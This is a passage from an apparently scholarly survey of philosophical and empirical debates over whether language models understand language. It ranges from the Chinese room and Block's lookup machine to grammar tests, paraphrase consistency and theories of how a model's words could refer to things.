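Most philosophers agree with him about the room itself. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers whether the room understands Chinese. According to SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *what philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 67% thought that it does not and 18% thought that it does. One can agree with the 67% without accepting that no program could ever understand anything. The argument establishes only that carrying out the steps that lead to good answers does not guarantee that whoever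 carries them out understands the answers.

### Block's machine

A year later, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose contents leave much less room for argument. He considers every conversation that two people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, so in principle a large team with plenty of time could pick out those in which one party always replies sensibly, for instance by choosing replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores all of these conversations. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further remark, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

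The machine would respond sensibly to anything anyone typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had already thought of. He compares it to a man who seems brilliant at chess until someone discovers that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

Block concludes that being able to give a sensible answer to every possible remark is not enough for intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason. How a system produces its answers also matters. He rules out only certain ways, such as searching a list that someone else wrote, and does not require the system to work as people do. If Martians behaved as we do but had a very different psychology, he would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

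One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences and an hour's conversation has 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute it. His opponents could change the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it avoids this explosion of possibilities. But that would concede his point that intelligence depends on how the system works inside. His argument therefore succeeds against anyone who says understanding is nothing more than giving the right answers.

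It gives much less reason to doubt actual language models. A model with a trillion parameters cannot store more than a negligible fraction of 10^1500 conversations, so if it replies sensibly to whatever people type, it must be producing most of its replies in some other way. Success in open-ended conversation is therefore good evidence that a model is doing something better than looking up replies, even if understanding does not consist in such success. Success on a fixed test with a few thousand questions is weaker evidence, because the model may well have memorised the answers.

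In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar accepts the conclusion that Block finds absurd. Pelczar imagines replacing a person's brain with a computer containing an enormous set of spreadsheets. The computer looks up each pattern of sensory signals, sends the listed signals to the muscles, and opens the sheet the entry specifies next. The person behaves exactly as before. Pelczar argues that the person still has beliefs, because beliefs are whatever is mainly responsible for the behaviour we take as a sign of belief, and that behaviour is mainly due to how the brain's outputs depend on its inputs. Pelczar also argues that evolution selected brains, and with them intelligence, mainly for their effects on behaviour.

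David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that such a system is static, because someone wrote down in advance everything it could do. Pelczar answers that which sheet is open still depends on what has happened to the system so far, and that a person could still have a mind even if a demon had written down all of their possible responses before they were born.

This is a good answer to the complaint about writing things down in advance. But the spreadsheets also differ from a brain in how they store beliefs. A person's belief that voles are mammals can contribute to thousands of different remarks and inferences. In the spreadsheets, nothing corresponds to that belief except thousands of separate entries, which are consistent only because whoever wrote them made them so. For someone with a model-based account, this is a strong reason to deny that the system understands anything about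 voles. Someone with an ability-based account need not accept it, and Pelczar's arguments are unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already lean toward an ability-based account.

### The intentional stance

Sahlgren and Carlsson try to avoid this dispute with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can usually explain what a piece of wood does by its physical properties, and what a chainsaw does by the functions of its parts. For animals and people, it is far more convenient to talk about what they want and believe, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. People sometimes take this stance towards tools too, as when they complain that a chainsaw doesn't want to start.

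Sahlgren and Carlsson base on this idea their prediction that the question of "true" understanding will become redundant. In their view, "understanding" is a term we use to describe how complex a symbol-manipulating system is, not an extra ingredient in the system. They compare their argument to the systems reply, since an observer of the Chinese room would also find it natural to say that the room understands Chinese.

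The intentional stance gives people a practical reason to talk about what a system understands, and they can check the expectations that follow. Someone who takes a customer-service system to understand a shop's refund policy will expect it to handle an unusual request correctly, and may be disappointed. Someone who took LOOK-UP to understand falling objects would expect an answer for 2.5 seconds and would not get one. So questions about understanding still matter to people who take the stance. They need to know how far its predictions hold, and examining what happens inside a system can help them find out.

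Dennett's stance works less well as an account of what understanding is. Searle points out that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and he regards this as a metaphor that proves nothing. Dennett's approach can handle the door, because a simpler explanation works just as well. Block's machine is harder to handle, because the easiest way to predict its replies would be to ask what Aunt Bertha would say. If Block is right that the machine understands nothing, then a system can lack understanding even when treating it as if it understands is the best way to predict it. Sahlgren and Carlsson add that machines described in this way need not have the same type of understanding as people, which leaves open their question about the way in which a model understands.

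### Whether understanding requires experience

Chen and colleagues report that earlier philosophers tended to dismiss the idea that understanding requires consciousness, but that some recent ones think it requires conscious imagination. Someone can know that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth and still learn something from seeing the two represented by a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The comparison may give them a deeper understanding of the same fact, or a different kind of understanding that a being without consciousness could not have.

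The case that understanding requires experience is stronger when the thing to be understood is a feeling. The philosopher Stephen Turner considers a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter can use the word perfectly well but lacks the experience. Similarly, understanding a grieving friend may require knowing what grief feels like.

Philosophers on the other side point out that the feeling of understanding something is a poor guide to whether one understands it. People can feel sure they understand how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. This shows that the feeling is not enough for understanding, but it doesn't show that experience is never necessary. A better reply is that experience may only be how people come to understand. Perhaps nobody can form a good internal model of love without having loved, but the understanding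 consists in the model. Chen and colleagues find it plausible that experience plays this supporting role. If they are right, a system that acquired the same model in some other way would also understand love, though nobody knows whether there is another way.

Whether understanding requires feelings therefore seems to depend on what is being understood. A system without feelings plausibly cannot fully understand what grief is like, but it is much less clear why it would need feelings to understand English negation or falling objects. Experience may also explain some of the appeal of the Chinese room. Chen and colleagues suggest that a Chinese speaker would experience something different from the man who follows the rules, and that this may be part of why people credit only the speaker with understanding.

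Whether a system understands does not settle whether it is conscious. On an ability-based or model-based account, a system could understand a great deal and feel nothing. Pelczar separates the two by imagining a "zombie", a being physically identical to a person but without any experience. Pelczar thinks the zombie would share the person's beliefs and intelligence, and so needs a separate argument to show that machines could be conscious. A lack of understanding does not rule out consciousness either. A system that did not understand grief because it had never felt any might still have other experiences.

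Deciding whether language models understand also doesn't settle their moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake. Many people base moral status at least partly on sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain. A newborn baby understands no language, yet it matters a great deal whether someone hurts it. Understanding chess better than anyone would not by itself make a program something we could wrong. Chen and colleagues note that trying to build machines with experiences would raise the question of what we owe them, but they leave it aside.

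### What makes understanding deeper

If a child says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round it, a primary-school teacher may agree that the child understands why the Earth orbits the Sun. The same answer would not be enough in a university seminar on astrophysics. Wei (2026) uses this example in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* to introduce a logic for degrees of understanding. Uᵢⁿφ means that person i meets the nth standard for understanding why φ is true. Anyone who meets a higher standard also meets all the lower ones, and ideal understanding means meeting every standard. (i ≻ j)φ means that i understands why φ is true better than j does.

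These comparisons concern one fact at a time, so i can understand orbits better than j does but tides less well. Wei deliberately leaves open what makes one standard more demanding than another. On a model-based account, a deeper understanding might rest on more basic principles. Newton's laws, for example, are deeper than Kepler's because one can derive Kepler's from them. By this measure EQUATION is still fairly shallow, because someone has to supply the value of g. A system that contained Newton's law of gravitation could calculate the Moon's g from its mass and radius.

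On an ability-based account, deeper understanding means succeeding more reliably or at a wider range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. If understanding depends on history, deeper understanding means having more links to the thing understood, or more direct or accurate ones. If it depends on experience, deeper understanding could mean having richer or more intense experiences of that thing. Someone who has read about strawberries and eaten them would then understand them more deeply than someone who has only read about them.

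A system can be deep in one of these respects and shallow in another. LOOK-UP with 60,000 entries succeeds with a wide range of falls on Earth, but it has no deeper principle than a list. A botanist who is allergic to strawberries may have a far better model of them than a child who has eaten hundreds. Developers often train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the student does as well as the teacher on every task, its understanding is equally deep on an ability-based account, but its link to the original human data is less direct. Chen and colleagues ask whether such a student understands less, and the answer depends on whether one thinks the student's history matters to its understanding.

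Training a model on machine-generated text can improve its performance while weakening its link to the world. But the two sometimes move together. If developers train one model after another on the output of earlier models, performance can eventually collapse, because the models lose contact with the original data.

As with separate scores for different kinds of understanding, which kind of depth matters most depends on the purpose. Researchers who study a chess program to learn new strategies care about what it represents internally, while someone who talks to an AI therapist may care whether it knows them from their conversations, and perhaps whether it feels anything.

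With people, the different kinds of depth usually go together, which may be why the single word "understanding" has been enough to cover them. Chen and colleagues give the example of the bar exam, which American lawyers take before they can practise. A law graduate with a high score has normally spent years reading cases and can be expected to apply the law to situations the exam didn't cover. GPT-4 has scored in the top 10% with no experience of legal work, and perhaps without the same ability to handle new situations. A law firm can reasonably assume much about a graduate from an exam score that it would have to check separately in a model.

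## Grammar, word meaning and inference

Structural understanding, a command of how expressions relate to one another, is the kind of understanding that people most readily attribute to language models. Someone who has it can tell that "The keys is on the table" is ungrammatical, and that "key" means different things in "the key to a map" and "the key to a cabinet". They also know that "Mary sold Tom the car" is a paraphrase of "Tom bought the car from Mary", and that both entail that Tom bought something. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) called models' mastery of syntax "almost undisputed" in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, but linguists disputed it at length over the next two years.

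### Testing grammar with two sentences

The usual test uses a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is grammatical:

- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a test in which the researcher gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The verb has to agree with "keys", the main noun of the subject, although "cabinet" is closer. The model passes if "are" is more probable, for example 0.12 against 0.03 for "is". The researcher doesn't have to ask it a question about grammar. A model that had learned only which words tend to appear next to each other would probably prefer "is".

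In 2016, Linzen and colleagues tested whether an older kind of network could match verbs to their subjects in number, using sentences from Wikipedia. It made errors in about 7% of simple sentences, but did much worse than chance when four misleading nouns came between the subject and the verb. BERT later performed almost perfectly, however many such nouns there were. Other researchers replaced the content words with random ones, producing nonsense phrases such as "the spoons to the weather". Even the older networks lost only a little accuracy, so they can't have been relying mainly on familiar combinations of words.

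A larger collection, BLiMP, has 67 types of minimal pair with 1,000 pairs of each. GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence 81.5% of the time, compared with an estimated 88.6% for an individual person. The average doesn't show that GPT-2 sometimes relied on shortcuts, which are surface cues that can give the right answer without the ability being tested. In a sentence like "Anna promised Tom to behave herself", "herself" has to match Anna, who made the promise. GPT-2 did no better than chance on sentences of this type, because it tended to match the pronoun to the nearest noun.

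Models can look much worse at grammar when researchers question them directly than when researchers compare the probabilities they assign to sentences. Dentella and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical, and got unstable answers with a bias towards yes. Hu and colleagues then turned the same sentences into minimal pairs and compared their probabilities. The models they tested got nearly everything right except sentences with one clause nested inside another, where people also do little better than chance. Dentella and colleagues objected that researchers can't measure such probabilities in people, and that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't. Millière accepts that the comparison with people is imperfect but thinks it still measures what a model is sensitive to. That seems right, since there would be no reason for a model with no trace of the rule to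 assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability in thousands of varied pairs.

### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish two abilities that such tests can easily conflate. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, while functional competence is the ability to use the language to think and act in the world. The distinction rests partly on studies of the brain. For example, some people with severe aphasia have lost most of their grammar but can still do arithmetic or play chess. Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of the time had a great deal of formal competence but uneven functional competence.

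In Lenci's conversation with GPT-3 about the man who grew 20 cm at the age of 60, the model answered in good English, so its failure was functional rather than formal. Inference can require either kind of competence. Anyone who knows the words can tell that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but it takes knowledge of people to infer that a man of 60 has not grown. If structural understanding includes knowing what follows from what, it therefore requires more than formal competence, and a model could pass every test in BLiMP and still make bad inferences.

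### Whether a learner of strings can learn structure

*How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) set off the most recent round of the dispute. It argued that models can help answer questions about the structure and learning of language without replacing linguistic theory. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* invited commentaries on the article and received 25.

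*Large language models are not about natural language* is one of the most hostile critiques of language models. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) hold that human language is a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures, in which phrases contain other phrases, and that these structures determine meaning. A language model, they say, analyses "flattened" strings of words by probability. They trace this approach back to 1913, when the mathematician Andrei Markov counted vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, and conclude that such a model can never have language as people do.

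Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that being trained on strings does not limit a system to representing strings. Children learn from a continuous stream of sound, yet nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. Probability and hierarchy are also compatible, since linguists have long had grammars that build nested phrases and assign each one a probability.

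Experiments can test whether a given model has learned hierarchical structure. One test is to turn a statement, such as "The boy who is tall can swim", into the question "Can the boy who is tall swim?" A learner that moved the first auxiliary verb to the front would produce "Is the boy who tall can swim?" In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained on this task learned the rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same training data with a more realistic training goal, and their models learned the hierarchical rule. Futrell and Mahowald also cite studies of the models' internal activity. They concede that the structures models build are sometimes wrong and do not always generalise as people's do.

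Bolhuis and colleagues' second argument is that models readily learn "impossible" languages, whose rules depend on counting words instead of on phrases, whereas children cannot. Kallini, Mahowald and others had reported in 2024 that a model learned English more easily than impossible variants of it. Bolhuis and colleagues answer that the hardest variant, English with the words of each sentence shuffled at random, is not a language. They add that later studies found models learning backwards English about as well as normal English. Futrell and Mahowald insist that every variant in the 2024 study was harder than English. They also point to a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment for its finding that only the possible rules engaged a language network in the brain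 in the usual way.

This matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to learn about children by studying models, but much less to whether a model has structural understanding of English. A system that could have learned backwards English equally well need not know ordinary English any less. The complaint that a model needs vastly more text than a child, and far more power than the brain's 20 watts, also matters less here because it concerns how the model learned.

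### What o3 got wrong

A more direct challenge came from Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, published in December 2025. They gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. It did well on the first seven, which included counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", working out whom a pronoun refers to, and recognising "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" as grammatical (dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs). Most of the rest gave it trouble:

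| Task | Example | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a string with an invented word, "glart", that can be a noun or a verb | "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts", which has one word too many | Accepted it |
| Judge a comparison that makes no sense | "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have" | Accepted it |
| Judge a nested sentence that lacks a verb | "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" | Accepted it |
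| Write a sentence that breaks a grammatical rule | Any rule would do | Offered "Who did who see?", which is grammatical |
| Judge 16 sentences | 11 ungrammatical and 5 grammatical | Rejected all 11, but also 3 of the 5 |
| Sort sentences by how acceptable they are | 10 that linguists rate as partly acceptable | Put only 1 of the 10 in the right group for the right reasons |

The model also failed to identify anything odd in "The salmon was fast and delicious", where "salmon" has to mean both a live fish and a dish. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the model relies on associations between words and cannot reliably separate structure from meaning. The best support for this is its attempts to write ungrammatical sentences. Most English speakers could do this by jumbling a few words, but several of the model's sentences were grammatical and only strange in content.

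Several of the other items are poor evidence. People tend to accept the sentence about Beijing too, until they try to say what it means, which is why linguists call it an illusion. They also often fail to notice a missing verb in nested sentences. One of the supposedly grammatical sentences that the model rejected was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize, so many careful readers would reject it too. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the prompts to human participants and that they used a small number of items.

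The commentators' main reply was that explaining grammar is a different skill from using it. Murphy and colleagues had also asked for a tree diagram of the sentence about the doctor. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Gary Lupyan calls it absurd to treat failure at this task as ignorance of language, since Lupyan's five-year-old speaks very well and can't draw such a tree either. Lupyan argues that language is for doing things, such as working out what people think or persuading them to help, and that a system that can do these things has learned language.

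Lupyan also reports some evidence on the explicit skill. In an informal experiment, people and GPT-5 tried to write grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible, and readers rated the two sets as equally meaningless. One of GPT-5's sentences was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". In preliminary tests, models that had only been pretrained struggled to write ungrammatical sentences on request. The ability seemed to appear after a little further training on ordinary instructions, which included no examples of grammatical judgements. If this result holds up, the further training probably taught the models to use a distinction they had already learned.

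Futrell and Mahowald tried a "glarts" question on newer models and judged the answers excellent. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out that the answer could change if the invented verb reversed the subject and object of "please", as "like" does. Their string had five words and a different pattern, so this was not an exact repeat of the test, and they say that one-off prompts are a poor way to evaluate a model. Still, o3-mini-high's mistakes can't be treated as limits on what a language model can do.

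Using a grammatical rule is different from explaining it, so a model that cannot explain a rule may still be able to use it. The same distinction means that fluent sentences show only that the model can produce them. Researchers have to give it a rule that familiar sentences do not follow to test whether it can apply one.

### Rules for invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages to models in plain English, with no examples of the output they wanted. To follow a description, a model had to write text unlike anything common in its training data. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama (which had received no training beyond text prediction), and two versions of Qwen, with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out reasoning first. They collected 50 outputs from each of these five for each of seven rules.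 A search of eight large training collections found no sign that the tasks or their answers had been in the models' training text.

The first family of rules concerned stories. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story. Another listed pairs of letters that are rare in English, but still asked for ordinary English. A third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models just echoed the prompt, the second and third prompts should have given similar results. The table gives the median percentage of letter pairs in the output that came from the rare list.

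| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | New language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen, no thinking | 0 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| OLMo | 0 | 3.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen, thinking | 0.03 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Qwen's last figure is low because the output includes its reasoning, which is in English. Without that text, the figure rises to 62.9%. Exposure to the rare pairs alone had some effect on every model, but the instruction to use them had a much clearer effect on four of the five. For Llama, the difference between the last two prompts could easily be due to chance.

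In the second family, the model had to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw", as in "The dog chased boilqw the cat". A stricter version of the rule said that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning to the first and feel random. In ordinary text, verbs that occur close together are usually related. Zimmerman and colleagues measured how similar the paired verbs were, using vectors that reflect how people use them. Under the stricter rule, similarity fell for all five models, though they also marked fewer verbs correctly. This is useful evidence about word meaning, because a model needs some information about which verbs are related to choose an unrelated one.

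The third family of tasks was translation, where answers can be checked against a key. One task combined about 15 requirements. For example, in the first invented language, "-qw" marked the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so a model that copied "-qw" would have turned "walked" into "will walk". A harder task had about 17 requirements, including replacing the space between words with a zero, and its answer consisted mainly of digits and punctuation marks, none of which appeared in the prompt.

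On the first task, all five models' answers were closer to the answer key than random strings were, but a model could achieve this by copying parts of the prompt. The harder task removed this possibility, and most of the models did badly. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with thinking sometimes matched the answer key exactly, which is very hard to explain by copying or by patterns learned from ordinary text.

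Zimmerman and colleagues reject the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", the view that patterns such as which words occur together can explain everything a model does. They offer their results as proof that models sometimes form abstractions guided by meaning. They do not claim that the models reason or understand as people do, and their tests cannot identify what the abstractions are. They also stress that familiar forms strongly limit the models, since performance dropped sharply when the output could not look like English.

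The study makes a good case against that hypothesis for models with further training. It also extends the conclusion to pure text predictors, but this is harder to accept because Llama produced the weakest results and showed no detectable success on the hardest task. Nor do the results bear on Bender and Koller's main claim. The models only related some expressions to others according to a description in words, and a critic can accept that they do this very well and still deny that they know what a dog is.

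### The same question in other words

Someone who understands a question should give the same answer when it is worded differently. Ohmer and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 for this consistency, starting from the philosopher Gottlob Frege's observation that "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet in two ways. They asked the model to paraphrase questions or translate them from English into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, then asked it both versions and counted how often its answers agreed. Because the model had written the second version itself, it was unlikely to take the two to mean different things unless it had paraphrased or translated badly.

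Agreement and accuracy are different, but they constrain each other. A model that names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German is consistent but wrong. But if a model is right 80% of the time in one version and 60% in the other, its answers can agree at most 80% of the time.

GPT-3.5 fell well short of such limits. When Ohmer and colleagues asked it who had won Olympic medals in downhill skiing, its answers agreed 88.9% of the time when they repeated the question verbatim, but only 61.5% when they paraphrased it. It named Brigitte Oertli as the women's bronze medallist in 1988, but Karin Dedler when the wording changed. A person who only vaguely remembered the results might do the same, so this example may be better evidence of weak knowledge than of a failure to grasp meaning.

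The results on paraphrase and entailment are harder to excuse in this way, because the questions contained all the information the model needed. One item asked whether "The Tabaci River is a tributary of the River Leurda" means the same as a sentence with the two rivers swapped. Agreement on such items ranged from 68% to 82%, depending on the language or paraphrase. An entailment item asked whether "I ended up talking to him again" contradicts "I haven't spoken to him again". The model's answers to the English and German versions of the entailment task agreed only 51% of the time. Ohmer and colleagues concluded that the model's understanding depended on the form of the question and was still far from human.

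That was a fair verdict on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Even then, they noticed that GPT-4 was much more accurate on the entailment task. A 2025 study cited by Futrell and Mahowald gives some reason to expect better consistency too, since it found that models represent grammar in ways that carry over from one language to another. But a model can use the same grammatical representations for English and Swedish and still answer a question differently in the two. Futrell and Mahowald also acknowledge that research on models' language abilities has focused too heavily on English, so a high score for structural understanding of English doesn't establish that models understand the structure of other languages equally well.

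## Whether a model's words refer to things in the world

A model may correctly describe strawberries as red, growing close to the ground and used in jam, and still be unable to pick one out of a bowl of fruit. Such a model lacks referential understanding. A separate question is whether its word "strawberry" refers to strawberries. If the model writes "Strawberries grow on trees", it may have written something false about strawberries, or only a string of letters that readers take to be about them. The two questions can have different answers, because people can refer to things they could not recognise, as most do when they mention Aristotle.

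### A dictionary with no way out

Bender and Koller took their example of the Chinese–Chinese dictionary from Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). For someone trying to learn Chinese from the dictionary alone, each definition would lead only to more unknown words. Harnad thought that learning Chinese this way would be difficult as a second language and impossible as a first. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in a similar position, but they already had a language of their own and knew a good deal about the world. Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols could get their meaning from anything except more symbols.

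Harnad did not think every word needs its own contact with the world. Suppose someone has learned from experience to recognise horses and stripes. If they then read that a zebra is a horse with stripes, they could recognise a zebra the first time they saw one. "Zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a reader must already know before a dictionary can supply the rest.

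Harnad was criticizing the AI of his time, in which programs manipulated arbitrary symbols according to explicit rules. He hoped that neural networks would connect symbols to things in the world by learning, for example, which features of an image go with the name "horse". Language models are neural networks, and their vectors are not arbitrary, since a word's vector reflects how people use the word. But if a network has received only text, its vectors only place "strawberry" near other words, such as "raspberry" and "jam". Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) therefore argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad's problem also arises for vectors.

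### What could make "strawberry" refer to strawberries

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the published answers into five positions and defends a sixth.

| Position | What would make "strawberry" in a model's output refer to strawberries |
|---|---|
| No meaning at all | Nothing, if the model has only learned to predict text |
| Meaning by inferential role only | Nothing, though the word still has a meaning, which consists of its links to words such as "fruit", "red" and "jam" |
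| Reference through structural similarity | The word's place among the model's other words matches the place of strawberries among other things |
| Reference through chains of communication | The model got the word from people, who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to actual strawberries |
| Reference for chatbots only | People's feedback, in further training or conversation, ties the model's use of the word to theirs |
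| Søgaard's combination | A structural match or a chain of communication, depending on the word |

Søgaard places Searle, along with Bender and Koller, in the first group, but suspects that its members would accept the second position if pressed. To infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle, a system needs the information that cars are vehicles. Models make such inferences about new sentences, and they are too small to have memorised all their training text. A critic can still call this ability very good syntax, so the difference between the first two positions may be partly one of wording.

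Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended the second position in 2022 by pointing out that many meaningful words, such as "nevertheless", have no discernible referent. This is a good reason not to treat reference as the whole of meaning. The argument is weaker for a word like "strawberry", because a shopper who knew only how the word relates to other words would buy the wrong fruit.

### Inheriting reference from other speakers

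Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words may refer even if the model has received only text. They draw on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that what a name refers to depends on the name's history, not on what the speaker knows. In one of their examples, Luke reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and texts the sentence to a friend. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Although Luke knows nothing else about Giuseppe Peano, he has said something false about him. If ants happened to leave a trail that spelled the same sentence, the trail would not refer to anyone.

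Luke's use of "Peano" traces back through other speakers to Peano, unlike the ants'. Mandelkern and Linzen observe that the text in a model's training data has a history like Luke's, and cautiously conclude that the model's "Peano" may refer to Peano too. By the same reasoning, its "strawberry" refers to strawberries because the people who wrote the text used a word that others had long used for the fruit.

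Baggio and Murphy reply in *On the referential capacity of language models* that this could work at best for names and for kinds of thing such as water. "Democracy" and "love" do not trace back to an object that someone once named. What "here" and "now" refer to depends on where and when the speaker is, and a language model has no obvious location. They also object that models process tokens, which may have no history as words. One tokeniser, for example, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". This last objection is weak, since a word spelled out in pieces is still the same word.

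Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that had accidentally spelled out English sentences. It might write as fluently as a model trained on Wikipedia, but they think it obvious that nothing of philosophical interest would follow. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree that this model's words refer to nothing, since the trails have no history of use. But then two models could be identical inside and give identical answers, although only one used words that refer. On this view, reference is not an ability of the model, so it would not help the model tell a strawberry from a cherry.

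Whether a model's words refer to things matters for whether its statements can be true or false. If "Peano" in a biography written by a model referred to nobody, the mistakes in the biography would not be false statements about Peano. Baggio and Murphy want to call them false, so they suggest that a model's text can be about Peano without the model referring to him. On this view, the text has the subject matter it would have had if a person had written it. That is enough for a fact-checker to judge the text true or false, and it requires very little of the model.

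Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, finds a gap in the causal argument that affects people's words as much as models'. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, "water" refers to H₂O, and not to a liquid on an imaginary planet that looks and tastes the same, because only H₂O is in the history of our word. But this doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, which is also in the word's history because every sample of water anyone has talked about contained it. The word "strawberry" raises the same difficulty, because everyone who has pointed at a strawberry has also pointed at its seeds and its skin.

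Something besides history must therefore determine what the word refers to, and one candidate is its role in inference. English speakers say that water contains oxygen and that a strawberry has seeds on its skin, which would be odd if "water" meant oxygen or "strawberry" meant the seeds. Models have learned a great deal about such roles, so the gap Ostertag finds supports combining historical and inferential accounts, as Søgaard does, at least as much as it counts against reference in models.

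Ostertag's own candidate is intention. Kripke required that people who pick up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. In *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) hold that words need certain intentions behind them even to have a literal meaning, and that models cannot plausibly have these intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* likewise denies that training on text connects a model to the chains through which people pass on names. Steffen Koch defends the opposite view, that names and words for kinds can keep their usual reference when models use them.

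New names are a problem for the view that a model's words refer to things only by inheriting their reference from human use. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) first defends the idea that models, like libraries, pass on what people have written. Even a new sentence can get its meaning this way if its words come from people. But a model can also invent a name for something new and keep using it, and no person has used that name before. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that such cases would be easy to explain if models had beliefs and intentions of their own.

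Søgaard objects that the causal view is too permissive, because a model that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop would be connected to human writers in the same way as a good model. This is a strong objection to treating the connection as understanding. It is a weaker objection to the causal view as an account of what words refer to, since printed words refer to things even though a printing press understands nothing.

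### Grounding through selection

A theory of reference could also require that the connection with the world do some work inside the system. Coelho Mollo and Millière first separate five things that people call grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, gives short definitions of them:

- Referential grounding connects a representation directly with things in the world.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with representations of sensation or movement in the same mind.
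- Relational grounding connects it with other linguistic representations.
- Communicative grounding is what speakers achieve when they adjust their use of words to one another.
- Epistemic grounding connects a representation with a body of knowledge, such as an encyclopedia.

Cojocariu thinks the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, but agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that only referential grounding would solve it. Other kinds of grounding mostly postpone the question. If the word "strawberry" gets its meaning from a mental image, for example, one still has to explain what makes that image an image of strawberries.

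Coelho Mollo and Millière, who summarised and updated their argument in 2026, set two conditions for referential grounding. A state inside the system must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have kept that state because it carries that information. A model trained on text can meet the first condition, since what people write about strawberries depends partly on what strawberries are like. The model gets this information indirectly, as most people do when they learn about quarks.

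They find the clearest case of the second condition in further training. Suppose a model sometimes answers that strawberries grow on trees and sometimes that they grow on low plants, and its trainers reward accuracy. Whatever in the model produces the second answer will tend to survive, because strawberries do grow on low plants. But the people who rate the answers reward what they believe, so if they all made the same mistake about strawberries, training would preserve it. The argument is more convincing when success doesn't depend on opinion, as when a program written by the model either runs or crashes.

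Søgaard lists Coelho Mollo and Millière among those who think that only chatbots' words refer, and objects that this view has absurd results. Suppose a pretrained model is already so good at conversation that further training changes none of its parameters. The models before and after that training are then identical. If copies of both spread across the internet, the words of some copies would refer and the words of others would not, though no examination of the copies could tell them apart. Anyone who thinks that reference depends on a model's history will find this less absurd than Søgaard does. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, even if nobody can tell it from a real one. In any case, Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively allow that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough for reference, especially in narrow domains such as the moves of a board game.

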